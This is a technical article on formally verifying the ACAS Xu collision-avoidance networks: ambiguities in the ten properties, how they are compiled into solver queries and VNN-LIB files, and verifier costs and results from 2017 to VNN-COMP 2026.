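The limit on heading leaves out half of the nearly head-on encounters. An intruder flying directly towards the ownship has a heading of π, which is the same direction as −π. The condition ψ ≥ 3.10 covers headings up to 2.4 degrees to one side of that direction. It excludes headings equally far to the other side because their values are close to −π, such as −3.12. In property 6, the distance runs to 62,000 feet, although the largest distance in properties 7, 8 and 10 is 60,760 feet, about ten nautical miles.

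Other differences arise when someone copies the ranges into a new file. The Vehicle tutorial gives the maximum distance as 60,261 feet instead of 60,760, and the ownship's minimum speed as 0 instead of 100. The distance error is harmless for property 3, which only covers distances up to 1,800 feet. The speed error matters more because the tutorial also uses the minimum speed to scale the inputs. It scales 980 feet per second to 0.275, whereas CAISAR scales it to 0.3. The tutorial's counterexample has an ownship speed of 980, but the network receives 0.275, which on CAISAR's scale means 952.5 feet per second, a speed the original property excludes. A property written in physical units is easier to read, but its meaning also depends on how those units are converted to network inputs.

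### Ties

"Not the lowest score" is ambiguous if COC and another advisory tie for the lowest. In Vehicle's definition, an advisory has the minimal score only if its score is strictly lower than all the others, so COC isn't minimal in a tie and the network satisfies property 3.

Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021) read the same words the other way in *SpecRepair*, a paper on retraining networks that violate their properties. Their version of property 4, which has the same postcondition, requires the COC score to be strictly higher than the lowest of the other scores, so a tie violates the property. The CAISAR tutorial contains both readings. Its explanation of property 3 allows the COC score to equal one of the other scores, but its code counts a tied advisory as minimal, so a tie violates the property.

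The cautious definition of "minimal" depends on the postcondition. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, but its behavior in a tie is unspecified, so it might issue either one. To be cautious, a tie between COC and a turn should therefore fail both property 3, which forbids COC, and property 6, which requires it. Vehicle's strict definition of "minimal" makes ties fail in property 6 but pass in property 3, and a definition that counts ties as minimal does the reverse. A specification that is cautious throughout needs both definitions.

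This will rarely change a result in practice, because it matters only if the COC score equals the lowest of the other scores somewhere in the region but never drops below it, which would be a coincidence in a trained network. If that happened, two tools could return opposite results for what looks like the same property.

### Scope is part of the property

The Vehicle tutorial quotes the English sentence and the numbers correctly but omits the list of networks, and its counterexample is for the excluded network N(1,7). The list is easy to omit in Vehicle because a specification refers only to a network called `acasXu`, and the user supplies the network file when running the verifier. The language's designers chose this deliberately so that people could use one specification to train or test many candidate networks. But nothing in the formula stops a user from supplying a network it was never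 meant for.

Katz and colleagues don't explain why they excluded N(1,7), N(1,8) and N(1,9). A likely reason is that COC is still reasonable advice when the previous advisory was COC and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another 60 seconds. But N(1,6), for τ = 40 seconds, is in scope, and there too the aircraft would pass each other long before losing vertical separation. Networks for high τ are also in scope if the previous advisory was a turn. Katz and colleagues note under property 2 that the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, which may be why they expected those networks to keep advising a turn. Listing the scope next to the formula lets a reviewer question these choices.

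Some authors list each property's scope, meaning the networks it applies to, alongside the property. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues formally define a property as a pair of sets, the inputs and the permitted outputs, which doesn't include the scope, but their list of the ten properties has a separate column for it. They use that column to combine the five properties that apply to N(2,9), which are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, into one specification. MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, also lists the networks for each property in its guide to the ACAS Xu benchmark.

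A property's scope can be misread even when it is written down. According to another MathWorks page, the network file names give the τ index first and the previous advisory index second. The page's own example uses the opposite order, as do Katz and colleagues. In that example, the file numbered 3_2 is for a previous advisory of weak right, the third advisory, and τ = 1 second, the second τ value. Someone who followed the page's description would check property 10 on N(5,4), which is for a previous advisory of strong right and τ = 10 seconds, instead of N(4,5), which is for strong left and 20 seconds.

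### Do people understand small properties better?

These mistakes are easy to find once someone looks for them, which is an argument for small properties. But several appear in tutorials by specialists, so small size alone evidently doesn't make people notice them. Controlled experiments give better evidence, though none has used the ACAS Xu properties.

Finney, Fedorec and Fenton (1997) ran the closest test of splitting itself, in *The effects of structure on the comprehensibility of formal specifications*. They wrote three versions of a specification for an office telephone directory, all describing the same behaviour, in Z, a mathematical notation that divides specifications into blocks called schemas. One version had a single schema of 110 lines, another had six main schemas of about 20 lines each, and the third had 18 small ones. Sixty-five computing students at the end of a one-semester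 course in Z each had an hour to answer 20 questions about one version. Some questions involved finding or explaining a line, and others adding a feature.

| Version | Students | Average score out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| One schema | 23 | 20.5 |
| Six schemas | 23 | 26.7 |
| Eighteen schemas | 19 | 27.5 |

Splitting the single schema into six raised the average by 6.13 points, but going from six to 18 made almost no difference. The evidence for the first increase is a little weaker than Finney and colleagues suggest. An ordinary pairwise test gives it a p-value of 0.023, but under a stricter test that corrects for multiple comparisons, the difference would have to be 6.63 points to be significant. The difference between one schema and 18 passes the stricter test.

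This modestly supports writing ten properties instead of one joined formula. It doesn't support dividing them further, since each ACAS Xu property is already much shorter than 20 lines. At that scale, good names may help more than further splitting. *Measuring the comprehensibility of Z specifications* (Finney, Rennolls and Fedorec, 1998) describes an experiment on names, comments and structure, and the 1997 paper reports that meaningful variable names affected how well people understood a specification. That favours definitions such as `directlyAhead`, as long as the names are accurate.

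Judging whether a specification is good enough is harder than understanding what it means, and people do it badly. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested this judgement using signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on how quantities change over time. Each of their 62 participants judged 30 cases, which showed a starting position in a simple game of capture the flag and a specification for one team's movements. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that met it would win, that no plan could meet it, or that it allowed plans that lose.

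Participants answered 45 percent of the questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent. Participants leaned towards approval, so they usually recognized valid specifications but also usually approved those that allowed a loss. In a safety review, approving an unsafe specification is more dangerous than rejecting a valid one. People who knew formal methods tended to score somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

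Siu and colleagues also found that presenting the specifications in English or as decision trees, instead of as formulas, made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred English. Length and nesting had no significant effect either, apart from a slight tendency towards more errors on complex specifications. This is weak evidence about splitting, because the specifications were all fairly short (17 to 49 symbols) and the study did not compare one long specification with several short ones.

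Training did not solve the problem in a follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024). Participants averaged 65 percent accuracy, and those who used active learning, with or without feedback, did not do significantly better than those who didn't.

The ACAS Xu properties should be easier to judge than these specifications. They contain only ranges and comparisons between scores, with no statements about time, and their reviewers would be engineers who know the system, whereas 49 of the 62 participants in the first study had little or no familiarity with formal methods. The capture-the-flag question is also closer to whether all ten properties together make a network safe than to whether property 3 means what its author intended. Small properties may well make it easier to check what each one means, but no experiment here shows that they make it easier to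 judge whether the whole set makes a network safe.

Siu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers example behaviours alongside a specification, but they have not yet tested the idea. For property 3, an example might be an intruder 1,600 feet dead ahead, with the two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second. A reviewer watching this encounter would notice that the aircraft meet in 0.8 seconds.

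## Turning each property into solver queries

Most verifiers can only check whether some input meets every constraint on a list. Each constraint is a linear inequality, such as "the COC score is at most the weak left score". The ten properties instead have the form "for every input, if P then Q", so someone has to turn each property into one or more lists of constraints, then work out from the verifier's answers whether the property holds. In 2017 this took custom programming. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) reports that each ACAS Xu property had its own version of Reluplex with the property written into the code.

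### Why "and" splits and "or" does not

Let A and B be two claims about an input. The following two statements are equivalent:

- for every x: A(x) and B(x)
- (for every x: A(x)) and (for every x: B(x))

Every input satisfies both properties A and B exactly when every input satisfies A and every input satisfies B. People can therefore prove each property separately and still claim the whole list.

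The rule also applies within a single property. Property 5 requires strong right to have the lowest score, which means a lower score than COC, weak left, weak right, and strong left. One can prove these four claims separately, at different times and with different verifiers.

An "or" in a precondition is just as easy to split. Property 6 applies if the intruder's direction is between 0.7 and π or between −π and −0.7, and it requires COC in both cases. The property holds exactly when it holds on both ranges.

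A postcondition containing "or" can't be replaced by a separate claim for each alternative. Property 8 says that in its region, N(2,9) gives either COC or weak left the lowest score. Suppose the network advised COC whenever the intruder was more than 10,000 feet away and weak left otherwise. Property 8 would hold, but "the network always advises COC" and "the network always advises weak left" would both be false. Checking those two claims separately would produce two counterexamples without establishing whether property 8 holds. Either claim, if true, would imply property 8.

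One workaround is to divide the region and prove COC on one part and weak left on the other. This is sound if the parts cover the whole region, but the border between them has to follow the points where the network's two scores cross, and nobody knows those points in advance. It is easier to restate the property. One of the five advisories is always issued, so "COC or weak left" means the same as "not weak right, and not strong left, and not strong right". These three prohibitions are joined by "and", so they can be proved separately.

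### Negating the property

Property 5 shows the whole procedure. SR is the score for the strong right advisory, SL for strong left, WR for weak right and WL for weak left.

1. State the property: for every input in the region, SR < COC and SR < WL and SR < WR and SR < SL.
2. Negate it: for some input in the region, COC ≤ SR or WL ≤ SR or WR ≤ SR or SL ≤ SR.
3. Attach the region to each alternative: (the input is in the region and COC ≤ SR) or (the input is in the region and WL ≤ SR), and so on.
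4. Send each of the four alternatives to the verifier as a separate query.

Negation turns "for every" into "some", "and" into "or", and each inequality into its opposite. The result of step 3 is in disjunctive normal form, a list of alternatives joined by "or", each made up of constraints joined only by "and". Each alternative is a query that a verifier accepts. Shriver and colleagues prove that the original property holds exactly when all the smaller problems hold.

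Negation swaps "and" with "or", so the number of queries can be surprising. Property 3 requires that COC not have the lowest score, which means at least one of the other four scores must be lower. This is an "or" with four parts, but its negation, COC ≤ WL and COC ≤ WR and COC ≤ SL and COC ≤ SR, needs only one query. Property 5 sounds just as simple but needs four. The Vehicle manual page *Verifying a specification* lists "and" under a "for every" among the features that tend to add queries.

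Each property should be negated before it is split. The CAISAR tutorial explains that its tool splits a disjunctive goal into conjunctive sub-goals for the Marabou verifier, which does not support "or", and then combines the results. This is sound after negation. Splitting property 3 before negating it would produce claims such as "the weak left score is always below the COC score", which property 3 doesn't require.

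The procedure also relies on each property having a single "for every". The negation of "for every input x there is an input y such that …" is "there is an x such that for every y …". A list of constraints on x and y cannot express this negation. Vehicle rejects properties of this form, but none of the ten has it.

### How many queries the ten properties need

In the table, an advisory that ties with another counts against the network.

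| No. | What would break the property | Queries per network | Networks | Queries in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | COC scores above 1,500 | 1 | 45 | 45 |
| 2 | COC has the highest score | 1 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | COC has the lowest score | 1 | 42 | 42 |
| 4 | COC has the lowest score | 1 | 42 | 42 |
| 5 | any of four advisories scores as low as strong right | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | any of four advisories scores as low as COC, in either of two ranges of direction | 8 | 1 | 8 |
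| 7 | strong left or strong right has the lowest score | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | weak right, strong left or strong right scores as low as both COC and weak left | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | any of four advisories scores as low as strong left | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | any of four advisories scores as low as COC | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | | 29 | 171 | 190 |

Checking each property on one network takes 29 queries, and checking all 171 property-network pairs takes 190. Properties 1 to 4 account for 165 of the 190 because they apply to so many networks. The number of queries is a poor measure of the work involved, since property 7 has only two and Reluplex still could not solve it.

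### Three queries or sixteen

The count of three for property 8 assumes that someone has simplified the formula. A program that negates the property mechanically turns "COC has the lowest score or weak left has the lowest score" into "COC does not have the lowest score and weak left does not have the lowest score". COC can fail to have the lowest score in four ways, because any of the other four advisories can score lower. The same is true of weak left, so the negation expands to 4 × 4 = 16 alternatives.

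Thirteen of the 16 queries are unnecessary. For example, one alternative is that strong right has a lower score than COC and strong left has a lower score than weak left. The lower-scoring strong turn then has a lower score than both COC and weak left, which the other three queries already cover.

With 16 queries for property 8, the total rises from 29 to 42 for one network per property, and from 190 to 203 for all 171 pairs. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) also reports 42 queries when Vehicle translates all ten properties. It gives no breakdown, but the match suggests that Vehicle expands property 8 in full.

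The longer version can also give a wrong answer. One of the 16 alternatives requires weak left to have a strictly lower score than COC and COC to have a strictly lower score than weak left, which is impossible. But the basic form of Reluplex that Katz and colleagues describe uses only =, ≤ and ≥. If someone writes both conditions with ≤, equal scores for COC and weak left satisfy them, whatever the scores of the other three advisories.

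The network's scores vary continuously, so if COC scores better than weak left at one point in the region and worse at another, the two scores are equal somewhere in between. The verifier would then answer SAT, and any network that uses both allowed advisories would fail the property, even if it never advised anything else. Ties rarely matter for the other properties.

Building property 8 from the Vehicle tutorial's definition of `minimalScore` also produces false violations, because that definition requires a strictly lower score than every other advisory. When COC and weak left tie for lowest, neither meets the requirement, so the input counts as a violation although both advisories are acceptable. Prohibiting the other three advisories avoids the problem because it doesn't involve comparing COC with weak left.

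Shriver and colleagues' tool handles strict inequalities differently. It replaces "less than b" with "at most b′", where b′ is the largest number below b that the computer can represent, so the impossible alternative still has no solution. This works for the floating-point numbers that computers use, but real numbers have no such b′, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Combining the answers

Once the verifier has answered every query for a property on a network, three rules settle the result:

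- If every answer is UNSAT, the property holds.
- If any answer is SAT, the property fails, whatever the other answers are.
- If no answer is SAT and at least one query timed out, the property remains open.

For property 5, suppose the verifier returns UNSAT for COC, weak left and weak right but times out on strong left. The three UNSAT results prove that strong right always beats those advisories in the region. The property is still unproved, but it can fail only if the network advises strong left, which is a turn towards the intruder. If the strong left query returned SAT instead of timing out, the verifier would give an encounter in which this could happen.

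The same rules apply across networks. Katz and colleagues got UNSAT for property 1 on 41 networks and timeouts on the other four, which proved the property for each of the 41 but left open whether it holds for all 45.

Engineers who only want a verdict can stop at the first SAT result. Running the remaining queries shows which other wrong advisories are possible.

### What the tools automate

Vehicle performs all of these steps from the readable property. Its compiler negates each "for every", expands the result and writes the queries. It also stores a tree that records how to combine the answers, including which to reverse. For each property, Vehicle saves numbered query files, a plan for combining their answers, the final result and any counterexamples. Vehicle translates the ten ACAS Xu properties in about half a second.

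Negation is the simpler part of this work. A user writes about feet and radians, but a query can refer only to the network's own inputs and outputs, which are scaled. CAISAR's scaled limits for property 3 imply that the first input is roughly

x₀ = (ρ − 19,791) / 60,261

The compiler has to solve this for ρ, which gives ρ = 60,261x₀ + 19,791, and substitute the result into every constraint. The condition ρ ≥ 1,500 then becomes x₀ ≥ −0.30353. Daggitt and colleagues use an equation solver for this step. Linear conversions like this one are easy to solve, but a specification may contain only conversions that the solver can handle.

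A formula for "lowest score" uses the network's output several times, and a naive translation would create a separate copy of the network for each use. Extra copies can make solving exponentially slower, so the compiler also merges those that have the same input.

A smaller example shows how much the translation changes. Daggitt (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, describes a network that steers a car in a crosswind from its current and previous position readings, x and y. To keep the car on the road, the network's output must satisfy this condition whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25:

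|output + 2x − y| < 1.25

An absolute value below 1.25 means that the quantity is below 1.25 and above −1.25, so there are two queries. After scaling, the positions run from 0.09375 to 0.90625, and the queries ask for an input with

- 16x₀ − 8x₁ + output ≤ 2.75, or
- −16x₀ + 8x₁ − output ≤ −5.25

The number 1.25 no longer appears in either query. Someone given only these two lines would have trouble working out what they are for.

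In *The CAISAR Platform*, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) instead add the scaling to the network itself as extra operations, so the modified network takes feet and radians and the constraints can stay in physical units. This makes the constraints easier to read but the network harder to verify. One of their verifiers, PyRAT, proved six of the ten properties on the original networks but only two on the modified ones, because the others timed out.

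DNNV, the tool by Shriver and colleagues, also extends the network, but for the output constraints. For property 3 it would add a small set of units that compute

ReLU(COC − WL) + ReLU(COC − WR) + ReLU(COC − SL) + ReLU(COC − SR)

Each term is 0 if COC scores no higher than the advisory it is compared with. The sum is therefore 0 exactly when COC has the lowest score or ties for it, and property 3 becomes the claim that this sum is always positive. A verifier that can only compare two outputs can then check much more complicated conditions. With this and other conversions, the 13 supported verifiers could run 74 percent of existing benchmarks, up from 30 percent.

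All three tools report results for the property rather than for each query. CAISAR gives one verdict per goal: valid, invalid, unknown, timeout or failure, where failure usually means the verifier crashed. Vehicle also converts a counterexample back into the quantities used in the user's specification.

### The VNN-LIB format

Most verifiers now read queries in VNN-LIB, the format of the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so verifiers adopted incompatible variants. It also did not define precisely what a query means, which made it impossible to prove that a tool had translated a property correctly.

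Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025. A query for property 3 looks roughly like this, after a line that gives the version:

```
(declare-network acasXu
  (declare-input  X real [5])
  (declare-output Y real [5]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] -0.3035) (<= X[0] -0.2986)))
...
(assert (and (<= Y[0] Y[1]) (<= Y[0] Y[2])
             (<= Y[0] Y[3]) (<= Y[0] Y[4])))
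```

The dots stand for the limits on the other four inputs. The last assertion requires COC, the first output, to have the lowest score. The query describes a violation, so engineers hope the solver returns UNSAT.

The word `real` is new. Aircraft computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation, but many verifiers treat the network as if it computed with exact real numbers. A proof about the exact version might not hold for the rounded one. Version 2.0 requires each query to specify the arithmetic. Someone who writes `real` accepts that rounding may make the result wrong, whereas `float32` specifies the arithmetic that the computer performs.

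Version 2.0 also removes the limit of one network per query. Its grammar includes "or", so the four queries for property 5 could go into a single file, though many verifiers would still have to treat them as four cases. VNN-LIB's Python package can convert a file to disjunctive normal form for verifiers that need it. The standard also defines a command that makes a verifier list the features it supports, and VNN-LIB collects these lists in a public database.

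Roy and colleagues reported in May 2026 that the teams behind several leading verifiers had committed to supporting the new version and that VNN-COMP 2026 would include benchmarks in it. Vehicle already produces queries in version 2.0, according to Daggitt's slides from June 2026.

### What a translation error would do

If a query is too broad, the verifier may return a counterexample that doesn't break the property, like the tie between COC and weak left. This wastes time but is fairly easy to detect by running the network on that input and checking the output against the original property. DNNV does this automatically.

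A query that is too narrow is more dangerous. The verifier answers UNSAT, the property appears to be proved, and there is no input to examine. Small slips are enough to cause this:

- **A threshold in the wrong units.** Property 1 limits the COC score to 1,500, which is about 3.99 on the network's output scale. If someone left 1,500 in the query, it would search for a real score above 560,000. The answer would almost certainly be UNSAT, whether or not the network respected the real limit.
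- **"And" in place of "or".** Property 7 fails if strong left or strong right has the lowest score. A single query that required both would find only exact ties between them and would miss nearly every violation.
- **A missing query.** Without the query about strong left, the other three UNSAT answers for property 5 would leave open whether the network can turn the wrong way.
- **Rounding.** The limits on `X[0]` in the query above have four decimal places. Converted back, they cover distances from about 1,502 to 1,797 feet, so the query misses about two feet at one end of property 3's range and three at the other.

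A quick test for an empty input region is to remove the output constraints and run the verifier on the remaining ones. It should return SAT. UNSAT means that no input satisfies the constraints, perhaps because someone mixed physical and scaled units, and any proof about the region is worthless. This test would not catch any of the four mistakes above.

Comparing verifiers catches a different kind of fault. When Alberti and colleagues moved the scaling into the network, maraboupy, a Python interface to Marabou, reported counterexamples to properties 4, 5 and 9. It had proved all three in their scaled form, and another verifier, nnenum, proved them in both forms. On property 10, maraboupy reported a counterexample even in the scaled form, while Marabou itself proved the property. The researchers think a difference in numerical precision may explain that case, and reported the inconsistency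 to Marabou's developers.

Such a comparison can only catch a fault in one of the verifiers. If the translation they share is wrong, they will all correctly solve the same wrong query. A proof that the translation preserves meaning would rule this out. Daggitt and colleagues argue that each step of their compiler preserves meaning if the equation solver it uses is correct, but they leave a full formal proof to future work. Such a proof needs, among other things, a precise definition of a query. VNN-LIB 2.0 provides one, which Roy and colleagues have also written out in the proof assistant Agda.

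## Proving the parts separately: cost, partial results and repeated work

In 2017, verifying a single property could take days. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to settle 166 of the 171 property-network pairs, with 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples. This took 877,353 seconds, or about ten days of computing, not counting the five pairs that timed out. Solving time varied greatly between properties, which makes these results a useful test of the claim that smaller properties are easier to prove.

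### The 2017 results

The averages in the table are per network and exclude timeouts. A case split is a step where the verifier treats a ReLU unit's active and inactive cases separately. The last column shows how much of a network's input range, by volume, the precondition covers.

| No. | Result | Total time (seconds) | Average time | Average case splits | Share of input range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
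| 1 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts | 394,517 | 2.7 hours | 37,131 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 2 | 1 proof | 463 | 8 minutes | 88,388 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 2 | 35 counterexamples | 82,419 | 39 minutes | 8,129 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 3 | 42 proofs | 28,156 | 11 minutes | 1,240 | 1 in 40 million |
| 4 | 42 proofs | 12,475 | 5 minutes | 570 | none (heading is fixed at 0) |
| 5 | 1 proof | 19,355 | 5.4 hours | 58,914 | 1 in 180 million |
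| 6 | 1 proof | 180,288 | 50.1 hours | 548,496 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 7 | 1 timeout | not given | not given | not given | all of it |
| 8 | 1 counterexample | 40,102 | 11.1 hours | 116,697 | 1 in 900 |
| 9 | 1 proof | 99,634 | 27.7 hours | 227,002 | 1 in 32 million |
| 10 | 1 proof | 19,944 | 5.5 hours | 88,520 | 1 in 29,000 |

The 84 proofs for properties 3 and 4 took about 11 hours in total, less than a quarter of the time property 6 took on one network. The average time for property 1 understates its difficulty because it leaves out the four networks on which verification timed out.

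The row for the only proof of property 2 looks wrong. It lists 88,388 case splits in 463 seconds, or 191 a second, whereas every other row works out to fewer than five a second. One of the two figures may be a misprint.

### Why a small region costs less

The toy network with two units needed no case splits once its input range was small enough. A verifier keeps lower and upper bounds on each unit's weighted sum, and a unit can need a case split only if 0 lies between its bounds. Each unit that the bounds settle halves the maximum number of cases. A wide input region gives wide bounds in the first layer, which lead to wide bounds in the next, so more units may need a case split.

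When several units stay undecided, it also matters which one the verifier splits first. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1, and computes

y = −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Over the whole region, 2x₁ runs from −2 to 2 and x₁ − x₂ from −2 to 1, so both units are undecided.

Suppose the query is whether y can be −0.5 or less. If the verifier starts by assuming that the unit for 2x₁ is inactive, x₁ can't be positive. Then x₁ − x₂ can't be positive either, so the other unit is also inactive, y is 0, and this case is finished. If the verifier instead starts by assuming that the unit for x₁ − x₂ is inactive, the unit for 2x₁ could still be active or inactive.

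Knock-on effects like this keep the search far smaller than its theoretical maximum. For property 4, the deepest chain of nested splits averaged 21. A complete search to that depth would end in about two million cases, but Reluplex made 570 splits per network on average. Reluplex also backtracks several steps at once when it can. If it reaches a contradiction after eight nested splits and the fifth caused it, it undoes the sixth, seventh and eighth together.

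Katz and colleagues also saw how much case splits slow a solver when they tried Gurobi, a general-purpose optimizer, on eight simple queries about two of the networks. It solved three in about a second each and failed to solve the other five in four hours. According to its logs, the five that timed out were the ones it couldn't solve without case splits.

The ten properties differ in their networks and postconditions as well as their regions, so they can't isolate the effect of size. A separate experiment by Katz and colleagues comes closer. They chose five inputs to one network and checked whether the advisory stayed the same throughout a box around each. Within the box, every input could change by up to δ on the network's own scale, where 0.1 is about 6,000 feet of distance or 36 degrees of angle. Reluplex proved the property for every box around three of these inputs. The table gives its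 times for two of the three, which the researchers call points 3 and 5:

| δ | Point 3 (seconds) | Point 5 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 863 | 14,560 |
| 0.075 | 436 | 4,344 |
| 0.05 | 99 | 1,331 |
| 0.025 | 53 | 221 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 6 |

Cutting a large box into smaller ones may not save time, even though each smaller box is easier to check. With five inputs, halving every side of the largest box gives 32 boxes with δ = 0.05. At 1,331 seconds each, they would take almost 12 hours, against four hours for the large box. Cutting it into 100,000 boxes with δ = 0.01 would take about a week at six seconds each. These estimates are rough, since boxes away from the centre may be easier or harder than the one Reluplex checked. Cutting could still help someone who has many computers, or whose verifier can't finish the large box.

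Property 3 takes little compute to prove, largely because it constrains the network's output on only one forty-millionth of the input range. Proving it does not reduce the work of proving anything about the rest of that range.

The volume of a property's input region is a poor guide to how long verification takes. Property 9 covers about as much of the input range as property 3, but took 27.7 hours to verify, compared with 11 minutes for property 3. Property 10 covers over a thousand times as much as property 9 and took a fifth of the time. One reason is that a region can be thin in one direction and wide in the others. Property 6 allows headings within only 0.005 radians, which makes its volume small, but it includes four fifths of all distances and every speed.

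The postcondition matters too, since property 9 takes four queries and property 3 takes only one. The networks may also account for some of the difference, since Katz and colleagues checked each of properties 5 to 10 on only one network.

Property 7 lets all five inputs take their full range, so the bounds start as wide as they can be and fix the state of few units before the splitting begins. Katz and colleagues blamed the timeout on this large region and on the network, N(1,9). They had similar trouble with a more ambitious property, that a small change to any input never changes the scores by much. Checking it requires two copies of the network side by side, with 600 units instead of 300, over a region that isn't small. They managed this check only on small networks.

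### Splitting a specification, a search or a network

The verifier made 548,496 case splits on property 6, which is still a single property. The splits are steps in the verifier's search, and nobody needs to look at them once it has combined their results. A case such as "the fortieth unit is active" means nothing to someone reviewing a collision-avoidance system.

Some verifiers divide the input region, which resembles what an engineer does when writing properties. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the developers' descriptions of several such tools. PyRAT can divide the inputs on small networks and splits on ReLU units in larger ones, while CORA does both at once. A verifier puts the boundaries wherever they help the proof, whereas an engineer chooses a region because it describes a kind of encounter,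 such as an intruder directly ahead. A reviewer can disagree with the engineer's choice.

A verifier can also work through the network one layer at a time. NNV, another tool in the competition, computes the set of values the first layer can produce from the input region, or a somewhat larger set that is easier to handle. It then uses that set as the input to the next layer, and so on. Only the last set, which contains the final scores, can show whether the postcondition holds.

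Verifiers do a lot of splitting automatically, so an engineer has less need to write smaller properties just to get a proof. If property 6 is the right size for a reader, the verifier can divide it further without a change to the specification.

### What separate verdicts preserve

If Katz and colleagues had combined all the properties that apply to each network and reported one verdict per network, property 2 alone would have made 35 of the 45 verdicts "violated". Those 35 verdicts would have hidden more than 100 proofs, because properties 3 and 4 both hold on all 35 networks and Reluplex proved property 1 on at least 31 of them. The timeout on property 7 would have made the verdict on N(1,9) "unknown", leaving at most nine networks that could have been reported as fully proved.

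The separate results contain much more information. They show that the networks do alert in the close encounters covered by properties 3 and 4, and that most of the failures come from a single requirement about distant intruders. They also show that five cases remained unsettled in 2017, property 1 on four networks and property 7 on one. Anyone with a faster verifier could retry those five and keep the other 166 results.

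### Property 7 and the results since 2017

Verifiers have since settled all five. The ten properties are now a regular benchmark in VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The benchmark has 186 instances, each pairing a property with a network. Properties 1 to 4 each apply to all 45 networks, giving 180 instances, and properties 5 to 10 each apply to one network, giving the other six. The organizers allow six hours per benchmark, as they did in 2025, so each instance has a limit of 116 seconds.

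| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 98.9% |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 98.4% |
| nnenum | 139 | 44 | 98.4% |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 49.5% |

The table leaves out six tools, whose shares ranged from 46 to 96 percent. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

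Ladner and colleagues list the instances by number without naming the properties, but the order is easy to work out. The list has four runs of 45 instances, then six single ones. In the third and fourth runs, the only violations are on the seventh, eighth and ninth networks, N(1,7), N(1,8) and N(1,9), which Katz and colleagues had excluded from properties 3 and 4. Five of the last six verdicts match the 2017 verdicts for properties 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10.

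The sixth is property 7, and the answer is SAT, meaning that N(1,9) advises a strong turn for at least one input. The fastest tool, α,β-CROWN, found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. Five other tools found one, and the remaining seven did not solve the instance.

A large region makes a proof harder, but it also leaves more room for a counterexample, and a verifier needs only one to disprove a property. In the 2017 robustness tests, Reluplex found a violation near one of the five inputs in 24 seconds with δ = 0.05, but needed 609 seconds to prove there was none with δ = 0.025. The quick answer on property 7 therefore doesn't show that today's verifiers could quickly prove a true property over the whole input range.

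The proofs have become much faster too. Vibecheck proved property 6 in 8.4 seconds, compared with 50 hours in 2017, and property 9 in 4.8 seconds, compared with almost 28 hours. It proved property 1 in under six seconds on every network, including the four on which Reluplex had failed to prove it. These times exclude each tool's start-up time, and part of the gain comes from running Vibecheck on a graphics processor. On networks this small, making proofs easier is no longer a strong reason to keep properties small.

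The effect of the region still shows in the results for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that never splits cases. It searches for a counterexample and, if it finds none, tries to prove the property from bounds alone. All 54 of its proofs were for properties 3 and 4, which together hold on 84 instances. It proved none of the other 55 instances that hold. These include instances of properties 5 and 9, whose regions are also tiny by volume, so a small volume wasn't enough for SuperSimple to prove a property.

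Relusplitter, another benchmark in the competition, is designed to make verification harder. It rewrites networks, including some from ACAS Xu, so that their outputs stay the same but more of their units are undecided.

The benchmark tests some properties on networks that Katz and colleagues had left out of their original scopes. These networks account for 11 of its 47 violations: five for property 2 and three each for properties 3 and 4. Within the original scopes, 135 of the 171 property-network pairs hold and 36 don't.

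The newer results also disagree with the old ones on only one property-network pair. Katz and colleagues reported violations of property 2 on 35 of its 36 networks, but the 2026 results have only 34. Five tools proved that the property holds on N(3,3), and six proved it on N(4,2). Katz and colleagues used Reluplex, which relied on floating-point arithmetic, and they warned that its safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee a correct answer. Rounding may explain the difference, or there may be a mistake in the table.

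Current tools also make mistakes. ACT reported violations of properties 5, 9 and 10, which other tools had proved, and nnenum gave one wrong answer on property 2. Until 2026, the competition accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints within a small tolerance, so one tool could get credit for proving a property and another for finding a counterexample to it. Now a counterexample must satisfy the constraints exactly to override another tool's proof.

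### Analysing the same network again

Splitting the specification makes a verifier analyze the same network many times. For example, five properties apply to N(1,1), and checking them takes 15 queries. If the verifier handles each query independently, it computes the bounds on the network's 300 units 15 times.

Of the 190 queries for the ten properties, 54 concern a region that an earlier query already covered on the same network. For example, the four queries for property 5 use the same network and region, and each checks whether a different advisory can score as low as strong right. Properties 1 and 2 also share a region on 36 networks. A verifier could in principle compute the initial bounds for each region once and reuse them.

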